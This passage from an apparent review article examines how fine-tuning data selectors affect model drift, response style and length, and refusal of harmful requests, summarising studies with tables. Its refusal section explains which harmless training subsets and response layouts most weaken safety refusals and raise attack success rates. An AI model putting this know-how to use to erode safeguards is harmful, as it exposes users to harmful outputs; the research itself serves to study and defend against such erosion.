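The scores also seem to depend heavily on behaviours missing from the results table, which omits two of the eight, calibration and jailbreak resistance. The diversity selector changed five of the six reported behaviours at most about a third as much as the quality selector did, yet its drift score is more than half as large. The exception is truthfulness, with changes of 0.5 and 0.7. But truthfulness cannot make up most of the score, because the loss-based selector changed it almost four times as much as the diversity selector did and has a drift score only 2.2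 times as high. If the formula has the form Zeng and colleagues give, the two missing behaviours must account for much of the total.

The ranking of the ordinary selectors is better supported. The diversity selector changed each of the six reported behaviours least, so its overall effect would be the smallest of the three under any weighting of those behaviours. Zeng and colleagues also recalculated the scores with a rule-based judge, a language-model judge and a combination of both, and the order stayed the same. They emphasise the order more than the exact values. The judges assessed the same trained models, though, so this check doesn't show whether training the models again would produce the same order.

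### How much could be chance

A change in an individual behaviour has to be compared with the normal variation between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of a model with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models may vary less, and a harmfulness score is not a refusal rate, so this figure is a rough upper guide for Llama 3.1 8B.

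If refusal of harmful requests had a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The changes from baseline for the loss-based selector (−4.3) and the quality-based selector (+3.9) would then be clear, but the diversity selector's +1.1 would remain doubtful. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the standard error would be 3.3, and neither of the larger changes would be clear on its own. The 8.2-point gap between the loss-based and quality-based selectors would still be about 2.5 standard errors.

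Small test sets add more noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, includes two independent runs of the same configuration. After an attack, one model refused 20% of the harmful prompts and the other 40%, a difference of only two responses on a ten-prompt test. A change of 1.1 points corresponds to about one response in 90.

Zeng and colleagues planned a formal test for each behaviour. They resample the differences between paired seeds 10,000 times (a bootstrap) and count a behaviour as changed only if the middle 95% of the resampled averages excludes zero. This test is weak with only three seeds. A resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the smallest difference all three times. That is more than the 2.5% left out at each end, so the standard interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest and excludes zero whenever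 all three have the same sign. With no real effect, this happens a quarter of the time, so two of the eight behaviours would be expected to pass by chance. Zeng and colleagues also correct for testing eight behaviours at once, but the correction relies on the same three differences. Their tables do not mark which behaviours passed.

Other claims in the paper have no published numbers to support them. Zeng and colleagues write that topic balancing did little to reduce sycophancy drift, but the table for that experiment has no sycophancy column. They also describe comparing the models' internal representations before and after training, but give no measurements. The results table has no row for the model before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether training on a random subset made the model more sycophantic or less willing to refuse. Parts of the paper read more like a plan than a report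 of completed work. In the ethics statement, for example, they write that experiments "should use established red-team benchmarks".

The main experiments use one base model, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently to the same data. They thank anonymous reviewers but name no journal or conference that accepted the preprint. No public code, replication or published reply seems to exist.

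### An independent comparison

The nearest independent test measures different behaviours. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, on selected data in four settings and measured changes in abilities and biases outside the target task. Their diversity selector, Prismatic Synthesis, clusters candidates by their gradients and samples from under-represented clusters. They compared it with random selection and two methods that look for data similar to a target task: LESS, which compares gradients, and DSIR, which compares short sequences of words.

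The table shows how much each score changed from the model before fine-tuning, in points averaged over three seeds. Higher is better except for the stereotype score, where a change closer to zero means better preservation.

| Training data and test | Random | DSIR | LESS | Gradient diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: stereotype score | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Medicine: truthfulness | −6.9 | −8.3 | −6.2 | −8.0 |
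| Medicine: accuracy on a social-bias test | −2.6 | −0.4 | +1.4 | −7.1 |
| Empathetic dialogue: school mathematics | +6.4 | +6.5 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Empathetic dialogue: general knowledge | +3.0 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +2.9 |
| General instructions: general knowledge | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Selecting for gradient diversity preserved the model's other behaviour no better than random selection did. In most rows, the difference between the two is well within the variation between seeds. The largest difference is on the social-bias test, where the model lost 7.1 points with the diverse subset and 2.6 with the random one. Oddly, Jung and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.000 for the diversity selector on this test, while the other selectors varied by 1–4 points. The diversity selector also did not consistently beat the two target-based methods, whereas in the July preprint it changed every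 reported behaviour less than both of its non-random competitors did.

Jung and colleagues attribute the mixed record to the directions in which training moves the parameters. A target-based selector concentrates the update in one direction, so a behaviour outside the task will change a lot if it is sensitive to that direction. Diverse gradients spread the update over many directions. This may avoid the sensitive directions but isn't guaranteed to, and they write that diversity "does not reliably prevent off-target drift".

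The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Jung and colleagues did not measure refusals, answer length or sycophancy, and the medical pool had only 2,000 examples. Sampling from under-represented gradient clusters also deliberately departs from the pool's proportions, and gradients can group examples quite differently from semantic embeddings. A semantic selector might have produced results closer to those of random selection on the same tests.

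## Style and length

Style here means an answer's length, format (such as headings and bullet points), tone and hedging (how often it qualifies its claims). In the July preprint by Zeng and colleagues, the diversity selector lengthened the average answer by only 5 tokens. Length is the easiest of these to measure, but the others can change while average length stays the same.

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) measure several aspects of style. For each response, they count the words per sentence, the punctuation marks, and the bullet points, headers and bold text per sentence. They also calculate a standard reading-ease score and two measures of how varied the function words are (words like "the" and "because" that carry little content). They use the perplexity of the response given the prompt to measure how surprising its content is. Reading ease is their only measure of tone, and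 they don't measure hedging.

A dataset is diverse in style if these numbers vary widely between responses, and diverse in topic if the subjects do.

### Varied topics, similar answers

Suppose that a pool has two equally common topics. Answers about stains are 50 or 150 tokens long, and answers about tenancy disputes are 250 or 350. The variation in length splits into two parts:

variance of length = variance of the topic averages + average variance within topics.

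The variance in length for this pool is 10,000 between topics plus 2,500 within topics, for a total of 12,500 and a standard deviation of about 112 tokens. A selector that covers both topics but always keeps the longer answer reduces the variance within topics to zero. Length still looks varied because the standard deviation falls only to 100 tokens, but the selector has dropped the shorter answers on both topics and raised the average from 200 tokens to 250.

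Li and colleagues show how much variety in style can change when the prompts stay the same. They took 407 prompts from LIMA, where people wrote the responses, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. The table gives the standard deviation of each measure across the responses.

| Measure | Human responses | GPT-3.5 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 49.2 | 17.0 |
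| Reading ease | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| Layout features per sentence | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| Variety of function words (share of distinct words) | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Variety of function words (less sensitive to length) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity given the prompt | 1.53 | 0.64 |

GPT-3.5's answers were more alike on all but one of these measures, although the topics were identical.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the form of a response depends on the prompt. They split responses into content words and function words, then measured how much more probable the function words become when a model can see the prompt:

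dependence = average of log [P(function words | prompt, content words) / P(function words | content words)].

The result was 0.15 for LIMA prompts and 0.03 for programming questions from the forum Stack Exchange. The same calculation for content words gave 0.40 and 0.49. A prompt therefore determines a response's content much more than its phrasing. But the formula holds the content words fixed, and the topic can already be inferred from them, so the formula probably underestimates the topic's effect on phrasing.

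### LIMA

*LIMA* is the clearest case of training data with varied topics and a deliberately uniform style. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model on only 1,000 examples. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this view, the training responses should all demonstrate the same style.

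The researchers chose the prompts for variety. They took 400 questions from Stack Exchange, sampling fairly evenly from 174 of its communities, and 200 articles from across wikiHow's 19 categories. They wrote 200 more prompts themselves and took the rest from a story-writing forum and an older collection of language tasks.

They then made the responses more alike. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". Many of the answers they wrote themselves begin by acknowledging the question, and early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

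Although the responses were uniform in style, their average length ranged from 92 tokens for the language tasks to 1,811 for wikiHow. WikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but just over half of the response text.

Human judges compared models' answers to 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These were strong results for 2023, so a fairly uniform style did not prevent LIMA from handling varied requests.

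To test whether varied prompts help, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Style is one, since wikiHow's responses in LIMA are more than three times as long as Stack Exchange's.

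A third model, trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, scored 0.5 points lower than the one trained on filtered answers. The filters removed both poor answers and answers in the wrong style, so this result does not show how much of the difference came from the uniform style.

A few examples can determine whether a model handles a particular format. Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations. When they added 30, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. A method that selects a small dataset could easily drop a format this rare, and a diversity rule might help keep it.

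### Selecting for a consistent style

A company that wants its assistant to sound the same whether the question is about cooking or tax has no reason to preserve the pool's mixture of styles. SCAR is a selector for such companies.

Li and colleagues first compared human responses, GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and GPT-3.5's own answers to the same prompts. The rewrites kept the human content but changed its form. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version of the LIMA data and had a judge compare its answers with GPT-4's. The win rates, adjusted for length, were 1.9% for human responses, 3.6% for rewrites and 5.7% for GPT-3.5's own answers. On programming problems checked by automatic tests, CodeLlama 7B solved 26.6%, 29.8% and 31.0% at the first attempt, in the same order. The models did better with more consistent training responses, although the rated quality of the responses was similar.

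GPT-3.5's answers to the LIMA prompts were more consistent than the human ones, but they were also more predictable to a Llama model, with an average perplexity of 2.5 against 4.4. The benefit may have come from this particular style, which a model can perhaps learn more easily, rather than from consistency. Testing this would require equally consistent data in another style. Consistency also did not make up for errors. When Llama 2 13B wrote the programming answers, they were consistent but often wrong, and the model trained on them solved only 26.4% of the problems.

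SCAR is a small ranking model trained on such sets of three responses. For each pair, the main part of its training loss is

loss = max(0, α − R(a) + R(b)),

where R is the score, a is the response that should rank higher, b is the other response and α is a margin. GPT-3.5's own answers should rank above its rewrites, and rewrites above human responses. A pair counts only if both responses pass a quality threshold. The selector then keeps the highest-scoring examples in a new pool. Consistency is a property of a whole set, but SCAR scores each example separately, so in practice it measures how closely a response resembles one chatbot's style.

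Li and colleagues compared SCAR with other selectors by choosing 1,000 examples from each of two pools of 10,000, one of human-written responses and one mixing four kinds of GPT-3.5 data. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates of Llama 3 8B against GPT-4, in percent.

| Selector | Human-written pool | Mixed synthetic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| Random | 2.13 | 2.38 |
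| Equal treatment of clusters | 2.03 | 3.02 |
| Longest responses | 1.27 | 6.61 |
| SCAR | 2.67 | 6.61 |

The cluster-based diversity selector did about as well as random selection on the human-written pool and slightly better on the synthetic one. Li and colleagues suggest that both pools were already so varied that selecting for more diversity made little difference. The full data and the subsets from all the selectors scored similarly on the vocabulary measure that is less sensitive to length. This suggests that the diversity selector kept the pool's range of vocabulary, though vocabulary is only one part of style.

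SCAR changed the average style as well as the spread. In its subset of the human-written pool, layout features rose from 0.25 to 0.60 per sentence, and the text became harder to read, with the reading-ease score falling from 61 to 52. The spread of layout features nearly doubled, so the subset was less consistent in format. SCAR worked more as intended on the synthetic pool, where the standard deviation of sentence length fell from 33 words to 12.

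Selecting for style also lowered the score on one test. OLMo 7B, an open model, scored 38.6% on general knowledge after training on 320,000 examples, but 25.4% after training on the 10,000 that SCAR selected. The test compares the text of an answer with an expected string, so a change in format may explain some of the drop.

### Varying how users write

Varying the user's writing style can be more useful than varying topics. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) studied intent classification, in which a program sorts messages like "Can I change my flight?" into categories such as changing a booking. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 training dialogues for each of several conditions. To vary style, they told the model how the user writes, for example formally, in slang or in keywords. To vary topics,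 they specified details such as the destination and the number of travellers.

They trained two small classifiers on each dataset and tested them on a company's trip-planning conversations and on a public dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Classifier and test data | Neither varied | Topics varied | Style varied | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, company | 66.0 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
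| Llama 3.2 1B, public | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| DistilRoBERTa, company | 63.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, public | 79.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 78.5 |

Varying style beat varying topics in all four comparisons, and varying topics made DistilRoBERTa less accurate than varying neither. But for DistilRoBERTa, removing messages that did not fit their intended category from the plain data worked nearly as well as varying style, with accuracies of 66.1% and 80.8%.

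According to Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, varied style helps because it removes a shortcut. In another experiment, they used synthetic messages for two categories and human messages for all the others. The classifier's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on the two synthetic categories fell to 0.38, from 0.84 when every category was synthetic. They conclude that it had learned to recognise GPT-4.1 mini's writing style instead of the meaning of the messages. An assistant could similarly learn to use one source's style only for medicine if all the medical answers in its training data came from that source.

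These results are compatible with those for LIMA and SCAR, because a classifier should ignore the style of its input, while an assistant learns to reproduce the style of its training responses. Varied writing in the prompts may well help an assistant understand different users, even if the responses are uniform. But Abbasiantaeb and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so their study provides no direct evidence about an assistant's style. They also generated data to their own specifications, whereas a selector can only choose from the examples in its pool.

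### How length can raise a score

Length can influence a comparison of selectors even if nobody means to select for it. Suppose that a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. One selector happens to favour long training responses, and the resulting model gives longer answers than the baseline on 80% of prompts. That model will win

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

of comparisons without being more helpful. The quality selector's win rate in the July preprint was almost the same, at 56.2%, and its model also gave longer answers, though this does not prove that length was the cause.

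In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) deliberately selected for length. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA. GPT-4 preferred the long-response model's answers in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model's in 28.3%. On AlpacaEval, the long-response model's answers were 2.4 times as long as those of a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest quality scores.

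Zhao and colleagues argue that the judges were not simply rewarding length. They asked people to ignore length, and the new model still won 71.0% of 425 comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 also preferred the new model when the rival models had to write at least 150 tokens per answer. This second check is weak because the forced extra text is probably padding. The human study is better evidence, although people may find it hard to ignore length.

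The apparent size of the benefit also depends on the test. With data from OpenHermes, a dataset of about a million examples from many sources, a model trained on the 1,000 longest responses beat one trained on 1,000 random responses in 84.3% of direct comparisons and lost in 5.3%. On MT-Bench, which grades each model separately, they scored 4.18 and 4.06 out of 10. Judges may give length more weight when they see two answers side by side.

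Zhao and colleagues then combined length with diversity by choosing long responses while preserving the mix of sources in OpenHermes. This gave a slightly higher MT-Bench score than choosing the longest responses regardless of source. The resulting subset covers many sources, but its answers are still unusually long, so the diversity rule did not keep their length close to that of the full dataset.

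*SCAR* partly controls for the judge's preference for long answers, because its win rates estimate what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. With this adjustment, choosing the longest responses was the worst method on the human-written pool and tied for best on the synthetic one. Li and colleagues attribute the good result to Evol-Instruct, a method of generating complex examples, whose responses were consistently longer. Selecting for length therefore also selected the style of one source. The gain on the synthetic pool can't be due only to the judge preferring long answers, but it doesn't show that length itself is useful.

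People may reward long answers too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used preference optimisation to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on ratings from an international group of 1,500 people. They then had 530 of these people talk to several models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the fine-tuned models to the original. The fine-tuned models were also more verbose, even though the models that wrote the training responses had been instructed to stay under 50 words. The study did not compare data selectors, but its results suggest that researchers would still need to control for length if they replaced an automatic judge with people.

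### The missing experiment

Most of the evidence on diversity and style concerns average length. Semantic selectors without a quality score barely changed average length in the July preprint and in the DPP study on Alpaca. It remains unclear whether selecting for diversity preserves format, tone and hedging, or whether it would prevent a quality score from favouring one style.

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing models trained on data selected by a diversity rule, by a quality score, by both combined, and at random. They would give the models the same prompts and record the length, layout and hedging of the answers separately for each topic, including how widely they vary. They could also run the combined selector once with embeddings of the prompts and once with embeddings of the responses, to test whether it has to compare the responses to keep their style steady.

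## Refusal

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data, such as recipes, essays and spreadsheet formulas, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. This can happen with a random subset as well as a selected one, so a model can become less safe than it was before fine-tuning even if the selector causes no drift in refusal relative to random selection.

### How harmless data weakens refusal

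Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuning can make chat models give more harmful answers, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models separately on Alpaca and Dolly, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers that scored 5, called the harmfulness rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. After training on Dolly, the rate was 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

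Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is forgetting. Training changes the parameters that produce refusals, and nothing in the new data preserves them. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Almost every request in a dataset like Alpaca gets an answer, so training on it makes the model more likely to answer whatever it receives.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) cites research suggesting that safety training works largely through the first few tokens of a response. A refusal usually begins with something like "I'm sorry, but". If fine-tuning makes other openings more probable, the model may start to answer a harmful request and then continue.

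*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the response in each training example with the response the model would have given before training. If the model would have answered the prompt anyway, training on an answer hardly affects refusal. But if it would have refused a harmless prompt, the example trains it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then do the same with harmful requests. Across four training sets with identical harmless answers, harmfulness after training rose steadily with the share of prompts that the model had refused beforehand. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the change carries over to harmful requests only if the model can't fit the examples by learning a superficial rule.

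This makes over-refusal hard to correct, because training a model on helpful answers to harmless prompts it refuses, the obvious remedy, is also most likely to weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues also gave one weakened model 200 ordinary harmless instructions. It refused 3.5% of them, up from 3.0% before training, so testing with everyday requests would not have revealed the weakened refusal. Everyday requests are also a poor test of over-refusal, which mostly affects prompts that sound dangerous.

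The loss of refusal varies with the model and the training. In *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples barely affected three newer models. Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score rose from 1.01 before any fine-tuning to 1.13 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much refusal a current model would lose. Tests that use only plain requests may also miss some of the damage. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed a fifth of a modern fine-tuning dataset and reduced the success of an automated attack by up to 22%.

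### The same topics, different refusals

He et al. tested whether some harmless examples weaken refusal more than others. They used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 of the remaining examples at a time. Some sets were random, and others were chosen for their similarity to known harmful examples, either in the model's internal representations or in their gradients. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on 520 harmful requests. The original model's rate was 0%.

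| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 similar to harmful examples in representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 similar to harmful examples in gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on two harmless subsets of the same size, from the same pool, gave attack success rates of 13% and 71%. The difference is far larger than the variation between the five runs for each subset. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, about the same as the more damaging harmless subset.

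The layout of training responses can weaken refusal even when the topics stay the same. He et al. took random Alpaca examples and changed only the layout of the responses, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. A selector that embeds only the instruction could not tell the two versions apart, because their questions were identical. A selector that prefers one layout because it looks like better writing might therefore weaken refusal without changing the mixture of topics.

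They also selected examples from a dataset of school mathematics problems only. Training on the 100 examples that their gradient method ranked as most damaging gave an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for a random 100 and 19.4% for the 100 ranked as least damaging. The three models solved 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2% of the test problems, so a developer who checked only the subject and the mathematics score would have found the datasets nearly equal. Results for the random and least damaging sets varied a lot between runs, so only the difference between the most and least damaging sets is clear.

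Topic still has some influence. The random mathematics examples did more damage than random Alpaca examples, although the two datasets differ in more than topic. A selector that gives every topic equal weight could therefore change refusal by changing how much mathematics the training data contains.

The choice of examples can also improve safety. According to *DataShield* (2026), models became safer after training on the 1,000 harmless examples with the lowest estimated risk. It is less clear what ordinary selectors do with the damaging examples. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually put such examples straight into the training set without checking whether they would pass a quality filter.

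Newer models seem less sensitive to the particular examples that He and colleagues found. Compared with 100 random examples, the Alpaca set chosen by internal representation raised attack success from 25.9% to 57.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 34.2% to 49.3% on Gemma 7B. In the 2026 experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, a similar set raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score to 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data, but hardly affected Qwen3 4B (1.04 against 1.00).

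### Would diversity selectors pick the damaging examples?

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that unusual examples in harmless datasets are especially damaging to refusal. They call an example unusual if it has an exceptionally strong influence on the model. Farthest-first traversal instead selects examples that are far from the rest in embedding space, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to it.

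An example can be semantically unusual but easy for the model to predict, or the reverse. An everyday recipe in a pool of programming questions is far from the other examples, but a chat model predicts it easily and learns little from it. A strange answer to a common programming question may change the model a good deal, but it has many close neighbours if the selector embeds only the prompts. Garbled text would probably be both semantically unusual and hard to predict.

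No published study seems to have tested whether diversity selectors over-pick the damaging examples, so what follows is inference. Suppose a pool of 50,000 examples contains 100 damaging ones and the budget is 5,000. A random subset would contain about 10 of them. Suppose also that 50 of the damaging examples are isolated enough for a farthest-first selector to take them all, and that it takes the other 50 at the ordinary rate of 10%. Its subset would then contain 55 damaging examples, an enrichment ratio of 5.5, but they would still make up only 1.1% of the subset.

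Results from He and colleagues suggest that other data dilutes the effect. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples gave 71.0%, but training on the whole Alpaca dataset, which includes them, gave 34.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because training made five passes over the small sets and only one over the whole dataset.

The risk probably varies by selector. Outliers add little to the facility location score, so that method should over-pick them less than farthest-first selection does. A determinantal point process on unscaled gradients is perhaps the riskiest, because it tends to favour examples with very large gradients, which is close to what Guan and colleagues mean by unusual.

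The little evidence available does not suggest that selecting for diversity has a large effect on refusal. The diversity selector in the July preprint by Zeng and colleagues slightly raised refusal of harmful requests.

### Covering the kinds of harm

The best evidence for diversity comes from studies of safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe responses. Developers often mix some into the training data to preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues added them to Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original model's 5.5%. Adding more examples soon stopped helping, so it makes sense to ask which ones to add.

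Safety examples may also need to cover many kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal more for some categories than for others. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where refusal was weaker. Safety examples that omit fraud, for instance, might leave that weakness in place.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested ways of choosing safety examples for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small number from a pool of 2,483 safety examples, which a language model had labelled by category of harm. The simplest method drew equal numbers from each category. Another took the examples closest to each category's average embedding, and a third selected examples by their similarity to labelled examples from another dataset.

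Pham and colleagues also sorted the safety pool by behaviour. Besides refusals of harmful requests, it contains safe answers to harmful requests, answers to harmless requests, and a few refusals of harmless requests. In a preliminary comparison using 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness most, so the researchers ran each selector again on those refusals alone.

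A reward model scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average was 2.37 without any safety examples in the training data. The table shows the averages with 150 safety examples.

| How the examples were chosen | Any safety example | Refusals of harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.48 | not reported |
| Equal numbers from each category | 1.32 | 1.19 |
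| Closest to the average of each category | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Similar to labelled examples | 1.29 | 1.44 |

Drawing equally from each category and using only refusals gave the lowest score, 1.19, a fall of 1.18 points. Adding 150 random safety examples accounted for 0.89 points of that fall, so about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on how the examples were chosen. Covering the categories equally contributed another 0.16 points, and restricting the pool to refusals contributed 0.13.

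Category coverage had the more consistent effect at this size, since all three selectors that used categories beat random selection. The restriction to refusals helped one selector, made almost no difference to another and made the third worse, so its average effect was zero. With 100 examples, the restriction had the larger effect. Equal coverage alone scored 1.82, hardly better than the 1.84 for random selection, and adding the restriction lowered the score to 1.59. The relative effects of coverage and refusal type are evidently unstable, and two of the selectors had only one run at each size.

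The table also lacks a random set of 150 refusals, so we can't tell whether refusals would have done as well without category coverage. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues rewrote the responses in another dataset as refusals, and random samples of these beat random samples of its ordinary safe responses at every size. This supports the effect of refusal type, but the rewriting also changed who wrote the responses. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 safety examples chosen by a behavioural signal came close to the results of training on all 40,000, which is a further reason to look at behaviour.

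The choice of examples matters mainly when there are few of them. With 500 examples, random selection and equal coverage both scored 0.64, and equal coverage of refusals scored 0.61.

Pham and colleagues' main model was apparently the version of Llama 2 without safety training, which had little refusal behaviour to forget. If so, their main experiment shows how well the examples teach refusal, although they describe the problem as forgetting. They also compared the combined selector with random selection on two models that had already learned to follow instructions. With 100 safety examples, the combined selector lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.70 on Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 on Qwen 2.5.

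Adding more safety examples also increased over-refusal, which Pham and colleagues measured with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The increase occurred with random selection and with all three refusal-only selectors, so they recommend a small, well-chosen set. This test did not include the selectors that used category coverage alone, so the separate effect of coverage on over-refusal is unknown. Restricting the pool to refusals of harmful requests might reduce over-refusal, because it excludes responses that refuse harmless requests.

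These results concern diversity within a set of safety examples. A general-purpose selector instead has to find refusals in a pool that also contains coding and poetry examples. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests make up 0.75% of the pool, roughly the proportion in the experiments with 150 safety examples. A random subset of 1,000 examples would contain about seven or eight refusals. If the pool's refusals are split evenly among 14 categories of harm, about eight categories would have no refusals in the subset.

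A diversity selector could cover different kinds of harm better, but only if its embeddings or labels distinguish them, such as fraud from malware. The July preprint puts all policy-sensitive requests in one of its six subject categories, so balancing the categories would not ensure that the subset covers each kind of harm.

### Safety data and later tasks

A developer may also want refusal to survive later fine-tuning by other people. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies how that survival depends on the original safety data.

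Hsiung and colleagues looked for harmless data that weakens refusal. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's internal representations and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from one cluster. This weakened refusal about 16% more than a set chosen for its similarity to harmful examples, and the result was similar with Dolly. They suggest that a model overfits to such uniform data, which weakens its refusals.

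This would favour diversity in the later fine-tuning data. But the cluster they chose for Alpaca has the same format that dominated He and colleagues' most damaging examples, so the format rather than the uniformity could have caused the damage. Clusters with other formats would have made a better test. The result is compatible with the finding about unusual examples, because an example can be unusual for the model even if it belongs to a highly uniform set.

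For the main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues took Llama 2 models with no safety training and trained them on 52,000 ordinary conversations together with safety examples from a pool of about 7,700. To choose these examples, they ranked the pool by average similarity to the data for a later task, which was either Alpaca or a dataset of 16,000 dialogues with summaries. They kept 1,000 or 5,000 examples, which were the most similar, the least similar or chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the models on the later task. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the fine-tuned models answered unsafely.

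| Model and later task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, summaries | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, summaries | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, summaries | 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
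| 13B, summaries | 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The safety examples least similar to the later task's data gave the best result in every row, by up to 10.3 points over the most similar ones. Hsiung and colleagues think that refusal learned from data close to the later task is easier to overwrite. If so, random sets should fall in between, but they did worst in three of the eight rows. Part of the gap may also have existed before the later training, at least for the 13B models with 5,000 examples, whose average rate of unsafe answers was already 16.7% for the most similar sets and 10.3% for the least similar.

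The number of safety examples often mattered more than their similarity to the task. Training on the full pool gave lower rates of unsafe answers than any of the subsets in the table, such as 32.3% for the 7B model after Alpaca and 53.3% for the 13B model after the summaries. When the later data was openly harmful, low similarity no longer reliably helped. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 69.7% of prompts with the least similar set and 67.0% with the most similar. Hsiung and colleagues also scored the models' usefulness in general conversation and summarising, but those scores don't measure whether the safer models refused more harmless requests.

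Low similarity to a later task is a different property from diversity. If the task is at 0 on a line and five safety examples are at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the three least similar to the task are 8, 9 and 10, which lie close together. Farthest-first traversal starting from 1 would pick 1, 10 and 8, which includes the example nearest to the task. Selecting for low similarity also requires knowing the later task, whereas a diversity score depends only on how the chosen examples relate to each other or to their pool.

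## Sycophancy

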